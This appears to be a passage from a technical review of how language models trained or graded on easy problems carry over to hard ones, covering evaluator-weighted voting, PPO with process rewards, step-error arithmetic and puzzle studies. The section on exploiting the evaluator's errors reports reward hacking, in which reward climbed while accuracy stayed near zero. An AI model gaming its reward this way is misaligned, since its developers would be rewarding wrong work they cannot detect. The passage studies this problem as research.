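Once the evaluator is trained, the generator writes many solutions to each hard question and the evaluator scores them. Majority voting picks the most common answer and needs no evaluator. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The table gives invented scores for seven solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 15.

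| Final answer | Scores of the solutions | Number of solutions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks 12 because four solutions give that answer. Best-of-n picks 20 because the solution with that answer has the highest single score. Weighted voting picks 15.

A level 5 problem from the experiment shows the same effect. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel a hallway, and the task is to find the hallway's length in metres. The most common answer was 36, which came from 139 solutions with a total score of 11.3. One of these solutions had mixed up hours and seconds. The correct answer, 10, came from 99 solutions, but their total score was 23.7.

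Sun and colleagues report that weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, with a larger margin on harder problems. They conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. The evaluators transferred best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability. In their best result, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the whole test by choosing among 1,024 solutions per problem. A generator of the same size trained on the easy part of PRM800K scored 46.0% by majority vote over 256 solutions.

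Any kind of voting requires a way to tell whether two outputs give the same answer. This is simple for numbers, but two correct proofs may have almost no sentences in common, and two good essays may reach different conclusions. For most open-ended work, a developer would have to use best-of-n or reinforcement learning instead. In these experiments, best-of-n did worse than weighted voting, and Sun and colleagues suspect that choosing the top-scoring output exploited the evaluator's errors.

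### Training a model on the evaluator's scores

Sun and colleagues also used the process evaluator to reward the model in training, mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO reinforces solutions that earn more reward than expected and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The evaluator was the only source of reward on hard questions, while on easy questions the model was also rewarded for a correct final answer.

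The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter models, in percent, when they wrote one solution per problem. "Easy" means levels 1 to 3 and "hard" means levels 4 and 5.

| Training | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| PPO on easy questions, rewarding final answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
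| PPO on all questions, with the evaluator and easy final answers | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| PPO on all questions, rewarding all final answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 13.4 |

With PRM800K, PPO on all questions raised accuracy by 17.2 points on easy problems but by only 2.7 on hard ones, from 32 correct answers to 39. Each of those hard scores has a standard error of about two points. PPO on easy questions with final answers alone reached 37 correct answers on hard problems, so most of the gain came without the evaluator. With MetaMath, the number of hard problems solved rose from 39 to 40 with PPO on easy questions and final answers, and to 42 with the evaluator and the hard questions. In both datasets, the evaluator and the hard questions together added two correct answers on hard problems.

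The other headline result, 34.0% on the whole test, comes from the MetaMath model in the third row, which scored 53.8% on easy problems and 16.0% on hard ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse solutions, reached the same three scores using only easy questions. When Sun and colleagues added hard questions to DPO but still supplied final answers only for the easy ones, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%. The 34.0% is therefore not evidence that the gain came from rewarding attempts at hard problems.

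The last row also supports easy supervision. In both datasets, adding final answers for the hard questions gave lower accuracy on hard questions than PPO on easy questions alone. Having the correct answers to hard questions is evidently not enough if the model rarely produces one. However, none of the scores on hard questions is high enough to show that training on easy problems solved hard mathematics.

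### Programs that have to pass tests

Sun and colleagues repeated the selection experiment on APPS, a programming benchmark. They trained generators and outcome evaluators on introductory problems and tested them on 100 introductory, 300 interview-level and 100 competition-level problems. Under strict accuracy, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test case.

Using the evaluator to pick the best of 16 programs, instead of generating just one, raised the 34-billion-parameter model's strict accuracy on interview problems from 3.3% (10 problems) to 10.7% (32 problems). This gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if best-of-16 had lost all ten problems that the single program solved, 32 gains against 10 losses would give a p-value of about 0.001. At least one of the 16 programs passed the tests on 55 problems (18.3%), so the evaluator still failed to pick a working program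 on 23 of them.

The number of competition problems solved rose from 0 to 3 of 100, which could reflect a real improvement or luck. With three gains and no losses, the p-value is 0.25, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 100 is about 0.6% to 8.5%. In a separate measurement by Sun and colleagues, one sample per problem solved two of the 100. Only eight problems had at least one correct answer among 16 samples, so even a perfect evaluator could not have shown much improvement.

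The interview result matters for open-ended generation because two correct programs can look quite different. The evaluator couldn't compare a program with a single reference, and it had learned only from introductory problems. But the experiment measured only whether the chosen program passed a fixed set of tests, not whether it handled untested inputs or whether other people could maintain it. The mathematics experiments likewise scored only final answers.

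### Evaluators with and without hard labels

To measure how much an evaluator loses by training only on easy problems, researchers need a second evaluator that has also trained on hard ones. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) made this comparison on geometry problems with numerical answers. It called a problem easy if its reference solution had one step, medium if it had two or three, and hard if it had four or more. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each of 184 hard problems.

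Majority voting got 42.9% right. Weighted voting with an outcome evaluator trained on easy and medium problems got 46.2%, and adding hard labels raised this to 53.4%. With majority voting as the baseline, the supervision gap recovered is 3.3/10.5, or 31%. That is far below the 70% to 100% that Hase and colleagues usually found for exam questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one concerns an evaluator and the other a model's own answers. Adding hard labels also gave the evaluator more training data, which may explain part of the difference.

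Weighted voting is especially weak on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. On a harder set of 441 geometry problems, Yue and Qu grouped the results by how many of the 16 solutions to each problem were correct. When only one was correct, weighted voting picked its answer 4.9% of the time and best-of-16 picked it 14.8% of the time. When at least three were correct, weighted voting did better, at 75.6% against 67.7% for best-of-16. Going from 8 solutions to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of weighted voting only rose from 37.9% to 38.0%.

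GPT-5.4 also checked the reasoning in one high-scoring solution with a correct answer for each of 195 problems from the harder set. It judged only 12 of the 195 adequately supported. GPT-5.4 can make mistakes, and about 12% of its rejections involved facts that the text description of the diagram didn't settle, but human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. An outcome evaluator can apparently give a high score to a solution with flawed reasoning.

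Evaluators can also remove good attempts before they are finished. In guided search, the model writes several partial solutions, the evaluator scores them, and the model continues only the highest-scoring ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models on levels 1 to 4 of MATH and tested them on level 5. They measured how often at least one of 32 finished solutions was correct. With an outcome-based evaluator, guided search scored 32.8 points lower than sampling 32 solutions independently. When training included level 5, the gap was 23.9 points.

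With a process evaluator, the two deficits were 39.1 and 37.8 points, so leaving out the hardest level made little difference. The generator's training changed along with the evaluator's, so it is hard to tell which was responsible. The count also favours independent sampling, because it doesn't require picking the correct solution out of the 32. But Yu and colleagues traced 81% of the outcome-guided search failures on level 5 to the evaluator discarding partial solutions that could have led to the right answer.

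### Checking the steps of olympiad solutions

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives evaluators a harder test, using proofs in which people have marked every step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads and similar competitions. Annotators, most with advanced degrees, spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, 78.5% of which were to open-ended problems. They failed a step if it was wrong, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

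One task in Hard2Verify was to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of an evaluator's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so it is low if either is low. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, an open process reward model, scored 37.3. It had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older benchmark whose problems range from school to olympiad level and mostly have short answers. Weaker general-purpose models failed mainly by being too lenient, and the weakest marked nearly every step as correct.

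Stronger models did much better. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 to mark every step, its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps averaged 86.5%. Automated grading of olympiad proofs was therefore feasible in 2025, at least to that level of accuracy. But GPT-5 was a general-purpose model instructed to grade, and Hard2Verify doesn't control for which labels the evaluators learned from. The drop from 78.3 to 37.3 also combines the effects of harder and more open-ended problems, better writers and stricter marking. It shows that success on an older benchmark is a poor guide to performance on frontier proofs, but not how much of the drop comes from training on easier material.

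Pandit and colleagues also address the claim that judging is easier than solving. They had the three models mark their own solutions, then compared the share of steps each model had written correctly with the share it marked correctly. The second share was usually higher, which they take as support for the claim. But the two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, because it would mark correctly only the steps it had written correctly. A higher second share shows that the models did better than approving everything, which is a weaker result than showing that judging is easier.

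### Exploiting the evaluator's errors

An evaluator can transfer perfectly, making errors at the same rate on hard problems as on easy ones, and still be less useful on the hard ones. Suppose it approves every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, about 95% of approved solutions are correct. If the generator is right 5% of the time, only 51% are, and if it is right 1% of the time, 17% are. Sampling more solutions makes the evaluator more likely to approve at least one, but it doesn't change these percentages.

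Calibration also suffers from this shift. An evaluator is calibrated if its scores match the real chance of being right, so that 70% of solutions scored 0.7 are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge calibrated on answers of mixed difficulty and then used on hard problems, where 83% of answers were wrong. The judge gave correct answers an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, but wrong answers were so much more common that they received nearly three quarters of the total reward.

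Reinforcement learning adds another danger, because it trains the generator on the evaluator's scores. If some kinds of wrong solution score well, training makes them more common, and the evaluator's error rate on the new solutions rises. This is called over-optimization, a form of reward hacking. When Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on process rewards alone in *Reward Under Attack*, the reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%.

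Developers can limit over-optimization by penalising large changes to the model, as PPO does, or by combining the evaluator's scores with a check of the final answer. The combination gave the best results on hard problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, but it requires an answer key. Developers can also stop training when real accuracy begins to fall, but measuring that requires correct answers too. Sun and colleagues chose when to stop by accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems appear to have influenced the result even though the models never trained on them. A developer without reliable answers to hard problems could measure accuracy only on easy ones, and might not notice that the evaluator had begun to reward bad solutions to hard ones.

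## Theory and puzzle experiments on longer solutions

A model can solve short problems almost perfectly and still fail on long ones, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be, and puzzles with adjustable length let researchers test whether accuracy falls by the calculated amount and whether training on short problems helps with longer ones.

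### How errors accumulate

Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step makes the result wrong. If the steps are independent, the whole solution is right with probability p^n. A 100-step solution then succeeds 37% of the time with p = 0.99 and 90% of the time with p = 0.999.

If p is the accuracy on each step, the chance of completing n steps is p^n, which falls to 50% at n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

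The same arithmetic affects the supervision gap recovered (SGR). Suppose a model gets 97% of steps right without labelled examples, 99% after training on easy examples and 99.5% after training on hard ones. The table shows how often it would solve whole problems.

| Steps | No labels | Easy training | Hard training | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.9% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 79% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 36.6% | 60.6% | 57% |
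| 500 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 8.2% | 8% |

Training on easy problems improves the model's steps by the same amount in every row, yet SGR falls from 79% to 8% as answers get longer. SGR can therefore be high on short answers and low on long ones, even if long problems contain nothing new.

Checking each step can make up for much of this. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and allows one retry. A step ends up wrong if the checker misses an error (1% × 10% = 0.1%) or if it catches the error but the retry is also wrong (1% × 90% × 1% = 0.009%). The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

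### When steps are not independent

These figures assume that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake later.

If errors cluster in a few problems, the model completes more solutions. A model that makes no errors on 90% of problems and gets 10% of steps wrong on the rest still has an average step error of 1%, but it completes about 90% of the 100-step solutions instead of 37%. However, retries help less when errors have a common cause, because a model that has misunderstood a theorem will probably misapply it again. If every retry repeats the original mistake, the checker in the earlier example doesn't help and success stays at 37%.

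Self-correction raises the success rate. If the model later corrects 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and success over 100 steps is 82%.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no plan or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

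Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as they added errors. Larger models did better with long records but still made more mistakes after seeing wrong answers. The errors were not independent, so p^n can be too optimistic.

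Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect and could complete many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5, released in 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors are independent, these lengths imply about one error per 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one per 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. Accumulating errors therefore do not put a fixed limit on solution length, although adding numbers from a list is much simpler than writing a proof.

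### Voting on a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied error correction to a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

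They gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, with a prompt containing the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes reduces the step error to about one in a million, which gives only a 34% chance of finishing this puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for a lead of three to suffice, and the system finished without a wrong move.

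The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible. But the method relies on errors that differ between samples. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that went wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of repeated errors, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

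If the model's most likely answer to a step is wrong, more votes make the error more certain. The answers also had to be easy to match, as with weighted voting, and someone had to divide the task into steps in advance. A known strategy provides the steps for the Towers of Hanoi, but for a new proof, finding them may be most of the work.

### What theorems about weak labels prove

Theorists have studied a related phenomenon called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher model's labels and becomes more accurate than the teacher. The teacher's labels can be wrong at any level of difficulty, whereas the labels in easy-to-hard generalization are reliable but cover only easy problems.

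In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the student's error is no larger than the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them. Charikar and colleagues had shown this for squared error in regression, the task of predicting a number. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the result to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual one for classification.

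For example, suppose the right answer to two questions is 3, the teacher answers 2 and 6, and the student must give the same answer to both. The student fits the teacher best by answering 4. The teacher's mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the disagreement is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and the student's error is 1, which equals 5 − 4. The student improves because it can't reproduce the teacher's inconsistency. If the teacher had answered 5 to both questions, the student would have copied the mistake. The theorem therefore guarantees no improvement on a systematic error that the student can learn.

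One condition is that the student must be able to represent the right answer, which resembles the requirement in elicitation that the model already has the knowledge. Another is convexity, which means that if the student can represent two functions, it can also represent any blend of them. Real language models generally don't satisfy convexity. Mulgund and Pabbaraju relax this condition for classification by blending k strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

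Other theorems give further reasons why a student can improve, again in simple settings. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear regression with a student that is no more powerful than its teacher and has too few examples to copy it exactly. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds a case in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, and conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small image-style networks and finds that a student can first correct its teacher's labels and then get worse if training continues.

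These results all concern predicting a single number or category for each input. A lower average error on such predictions doesn't guarantee a correct long answer. A model could assign more probability to the right words throughout a proof and still write proofs with a mistake.

Theorems about long outputs usually assume that the training demonstrations are correct. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that learns single steps and then applies them T times. Its bound on the gap between training and test error includes a term that grows with √(T/n), where n is the number of training examples for each kind of step, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles that term if n stays fixed. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies whether transformers can learn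 to reason over longer sequences than they were trained on.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) defines long-form generation as a task in which the number of likely outputs grows with the complexity of the problem. It proves that models with a fixed amount of memory eventually fail at such tasks unless they can use an external tool repeatedly. With the right tool and suitable demonstrations, these models can learn any computationally tractable task and extend it to any length. In an experiment, a Mamba model trained to add numbers of up to five digits could also add 1,000-digit numbers, though it extrapolated less far on the Towers of Hanoi.

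Malach and colleagues' definition includes addition, which has one right answer per question. Their demonstrations must also end in the correct output. The theorem shows that short examples can teach a procedure for long outputs, but it doesn't cover a model that learns from unreliable grades on essays or proofs.

### Written reasoning on harder puzzles

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested how training on demonstrations affects performance on harder versions of two puzzles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a bad push may be impossible to undo. The training puzzles had a 6 by 6 grid and one box. The harder tests had a 10 by 10 grid, two boxes, or both.

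Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and Llama 3.1 8B on General Points, a game in which the player combines four cards with arithmetic operations to make 24. The training data contained either answers alone or answers preceded by written reasoning. The harder tests used either numbers from 14 to 19, which never appeared in training, or a fifth card. The table gives success rates in percent.

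| Test | Qwen, answers only | Qwen, with reasoning | Llama, answers only | Llama, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, training difficulty | 98 | 100 | 92 | 99 |
| Larger grid | 64 | 53 | 53 | 60 |
| Two boxes | 35 | 57 | 30 | 58 |
| Larger grid and two boxes | 19 | 28 | 8 | 24 |
| General Points, training difficulty | 61 | 95 | 71 | 96 |
| Larger numbers | 2 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Five cards | 0 | 26 | 1 | 18 |

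Models trained on answers alone failed almost completely on harder General Points problems. Training with written reasoning raised success on problems with larger numbers to 80%, but most five-card problems remained unsolved. The Sokoban results are more mixed, and Qwen did worse on the larger grid after training with reasoning.

Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the reasoning after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, so part of the gain may come from copying a better solver. Lin and colleagues also reported the saved version of each model with the best average score on these tests, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The comparison is still a reason to train on easy solutions with their reasoning, because models trained on the answers alone learned little that carried over to harder General Points problems.

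### When written reasoning becomes a disadvantage

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that written reasoning can also hurt. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it was true or false, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They trained some models to write the proof before giving a verdict and others to give the verdict directly. The training statements had proofs no longer than the median, and the test statements had longer ones.

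Writing a proof before giving a verdict generally helped on varied collections of statements with fairly short proofs. It hurt on narrow collections, especially one based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons), where proofs can be extremely long. On that collection, a 7-billion-parameter model that gave direct verdicts scored up to 50 percentage points higher than one that wrote proofs first.

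The models that wrote proofs gave fewer wrong verdicts overall, but on long problems they often failed to reach one. Giving a verdict directly avoids this problem but doesn't help someone who asked for a proof. Tong and colleagues also replayed the written proofs in Lean and found that a correct verdict didn't always come with a valid proof.

### Does the order of easy and hard examples matter?

If hard problems combine the steps of easy ones, a model might benefit from mastering the easy ones first. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested this with generated word problems and puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For one type of word problem, the models trained on solutions with one to five steps and were tested on problems that needed up to 18. Some models saw the training problems in order of difficulty and others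 in random order.

The order of the training problems made no consistent difference. Llama 3.2 1B solved 5% of ten-step problems before training, 60% after reinforcement learning in random order, and 63% after reinforcement learning with easy problems first. On problems with 11 or more steps, the two orders gave 27% and 28%, compared with 3% before training. Supervised fine-tuning was less reliable and sometimes made models worse at harder problems.

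These results also allow a rough test of the step-error formula. After training in random order, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 90% of five-step problems. If its accuracy per step were constant, it would solve 0.90², or 81%, of ten-step problems. It solved only 60%, so its errors grew faster than the formula predicts. The 3-billion-parameter version solved 98% of five-step problems and 94% of ten-step problems, close to the predicted 96%.

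Practice on short problems can therefore greatly improve performance on longer ones. But Mordig and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the longer problems, so we can't calculate SGR.

### The same problem in words, graphs and code

In all these puzzle tests, the harder problems looked much like the easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that training on simpler plans helped with more complex ones, but it also varied how each problem was presented. The task was to find the shortest time needed to complete a plan if some steps could run in parallel. The same plan appeared as ordinary instructions, as a graph listing which steps follow which, or as input to a Python function.

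One plan described a first fishing trip in which buying a rod and buying bait each took five minutes and could happen at the same time. The shortest total time was 80 minutes, but a model trained only on graphs added up all the steps and answered 85. It had been trained to find the longest path through a graph, but it didn't apply that method to a plan described in words.

Mathematics problems showed a similar gap. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on problems written as code solved 58.5% of test problems written as code but only 24.0% of those written in words. After training on problems written in words, it solved 40.5% of the test problems written in words.

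The planning study changed only the question, and the answer was always a single length of time. A model that has learned from numerical answers and then has to write a proof must produce a different kind of output, because it also has to show why the result holds. If rewording the question can prevent transfer, we can't assume that transfer will survive a larger change in the answer. The comparison is indirect, though, since most of the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may connect the formats better.

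Lin and colleagues did change the output slightly. They trained models to play Sokoban by answering "up", "down", "left" or "right", then gave these moves new names, such as numbers, in the test prompt. After answer-only training, success with the new names fell to zero. The models could still play, since Qwen succeeded 93% of the time in a version that displayed the new names but accepted the old ones. Training with randomly chosen names for the moves raised success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%.

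Some practice in the target format may therefore be enough to restore transfer. In the planning study, a model that trained first on graphs and then on instructions in words solved 78.2% of the problems in words, compared with 69.8% after the same number of training steps on words alone. Reversing the order reduced the score to 43.1%. For proofs, the equivalent would be training on numerical problems and then on short proofs that people can grade reliably. But a program could check the answer to every planning problem, while the proofs would need a grader who notices gaps in the argument.

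### What exact puzzles leave out

Generated puzzles let researchers vary problem length precisely and produce new questions that the model can't have memorised. Their rules are complete, and a program can check whether a result is correct. Unlike someone solving a puzzle, someone writing a report or a proof has to decide what to include.

Some errors also matter less in open-ended work than in the Towers of Hanoi. A report can contain a wrong date and still reach a sound conclusion, whereas one false lemma may ruin a proof. A single figure for per-step accuracy can't reflect this difference.

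Puzzles also usually get harder by getting larger, which mostly adds steps of a kind the model has already practised, while a hard proof may need a new idea.

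## Training on checkable answers and testing on open-ended requests

In the puzzle experiments, a program could check every answer, both in training and in the test. Developers, however, often train a model on problems with checkable answers, and people then ask it for advice, explanations or stories. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such training can improve answers to open-ended requests, though less than training on open-ended requests does. Most of these experiments measure improvement by having another model compare two answers, which is weak evidence that either answer is correct.

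### Two training objectives

RLVR and reward-model training differ in where the score comes from. For a prompt x and a response y, RLVR maximises

E[v(x, y)], where v = 1 if the final answer in y matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.

E stands for the average over prompts and responses. Reward-model training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

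Here r is the score from a preference reward model, KL measures how far the model π has moved from a reference version π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. Developers fit the reward model to pairs of responses that people have ranked, so that the predicted chance that someone prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the first response scores two points higher, the predicted chance is 88%.

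Developers mostly use RLVR on mathematics and reward models on conversation, so comparing the two methods changes both the prompts and the reward. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models on chat prompts with a reward model. These models beat mathematics-trained models by 10 to 25 points on average in chat and creative writing. But other teams had built the mathematics models with their own data and methods, so the gap could come from the prompts, the reward or the rest of the training.

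### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Shangjian Yin and colleagues separated the two in *Where and What to Reward?*. Their main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model. Every run used PPO with the same settings, including β = 0, and 5,000 prompts. The mathematics prompts were competition problems, and the web prompts were questions with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only 4.4% of them were about mathematics.

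A program checked the final answers to math problems, and a small verifier model compared answers to web questions against reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model could score responses to any of the prompts.

The table gives results in percent. MATH500 has 500 competition problems with checkable answers. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended instructions and Arena-Hard has 500. On both, a judge model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the tested model's win rate. AlpacaEval also adjusts for response length.

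| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier model | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Program for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
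| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable answers can improve performance on open-ended requests. RLVR on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, although the training included no conversation. Much as SGR compares easy and hard data, we can compare this gain with the gain from chat training. Mathematics achieved 45% of the chat-training gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard, so the shortfall depends heavily on the benchmark.

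Yin and colleagues conclude that open-ended gains "require a reward model". Their results support a weaker claim, since RLVR on mathematics raised AlpacaEval scores by more than 25 points without one. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points. Keeping the reward model and replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts added 26.9 points. The choice of reward mattered more on web prompts, where the same switch from verifier to reward model added 12.7 points, perhaps because answers to those questions can differ in more than the final line. Chat prompts can't be paired with a verifier because they have no reference answers.

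The gain on open-ended requests from training on mathematics also levelled off early. After 5, 10 and 15 passes through the mathematics prompts, the AlpacaEval score was 27.2%, 29.7% and 29.9%. With chat prompts and the reward model, it was 42.4%, 45.1% and 61.2%. The last figure may be partly due to chance, since runs with two smaller reward models scored 54.0% and 53.5%, but those scores are still far above the mathematics run's.

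The evidence for a plateau is weaker for web prompts because the score was still rising at the end of training, from 31.2% after ten passes to 35.1% after fifteen. However, General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, scored only 30.3%.

Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, was nearly complete. Chat training raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for mathematics training, and 1,000 chat prompts alone produced a gain of 4.8 points. Very few of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, so they can hardly have taught the model much of it. Most of the gain probably came from eliciting skill that the base model already had.

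### Combining the two kinds of training

Developers can also train on a mix of mathematics and chat prompts. With half of each and the reward model scoring every response, the MATH500 score was about the same as with mathematics alone, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.3% to 54.0%. Scoring the mathematics half with the program instead raised MATH500 by 2.4 points and lowered AlpacaEval by 7.5 points. The MATH500 difference may be noise, because two runs of the reward-model mixture with different random seeds differed by 2.0 points on that test.

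Yin and colleagues also trained in two stages, which doubles the amount of training. Training on mathematics with the program and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2% on MATH500, 48.8% on AlpacaEval and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. When they reversed the order, the mathematics stage lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2% to 52.2% but left Arena-Hard at 80.2%. Later training on checkable answers can therefore undo part of an open-ended gain, at least on one of the two benchmarks.

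### What a base model has to learn

A base model has learned to continue text, and it often keeps writing after it has answered. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after RLVR on mathematics. A judge is unlikely to prefer a response that rambles until it is cut off, so part of the rise from 26.5% to 64.2% probably came from the model learning to end its answers.

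Scores on checkable tasks can be just as sensitive to form. Yin and colleagues found that many programs from the 8-billion-parameter version of the base model contained written-out codes for line breaks instead of actual line breaks. Converting them raised the model's score on one programming benchmark from 9.8% to 43.1%. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model scored 13% on MATH500, largely because it didn't put its answers in the expected template. Fine-tuning on demonstrations raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%.

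Better answer formatting explains little of the MATH500 gain in the table, however. Only 1.8% of the base model's responses contained sound reasoning but a badly formatted answer, while RLVR on mathematics reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6% of all responses. Fine-tuning on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions didn't help with conversation either, and left the Arena-Hard score at 25.5%.

Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is a cleaner test because the model can already converse. RLVR on mathematics raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Chat training with the reward model raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%. Training on mathematics therefore achieved 17% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 6% on Arena-Hard, much less than with the Qwen base model.

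This suggests that much of the transfer in the Qwen runs consisted of learning to respond properly. But mathematics training also improved Llama's mathematics less, raising its MATH500 score only from 43.6% to 46.8%, so there was less improvement to carry over. An instruction-tuned model that improved a lot at mathematics but changed little in conversation would settle the question. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, mathematics training recovered 43% of the gain on AlpacaEval and 59% on Arena-Hard, but this doesn't settle the question because that model was also a base model.

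### What the judges measured

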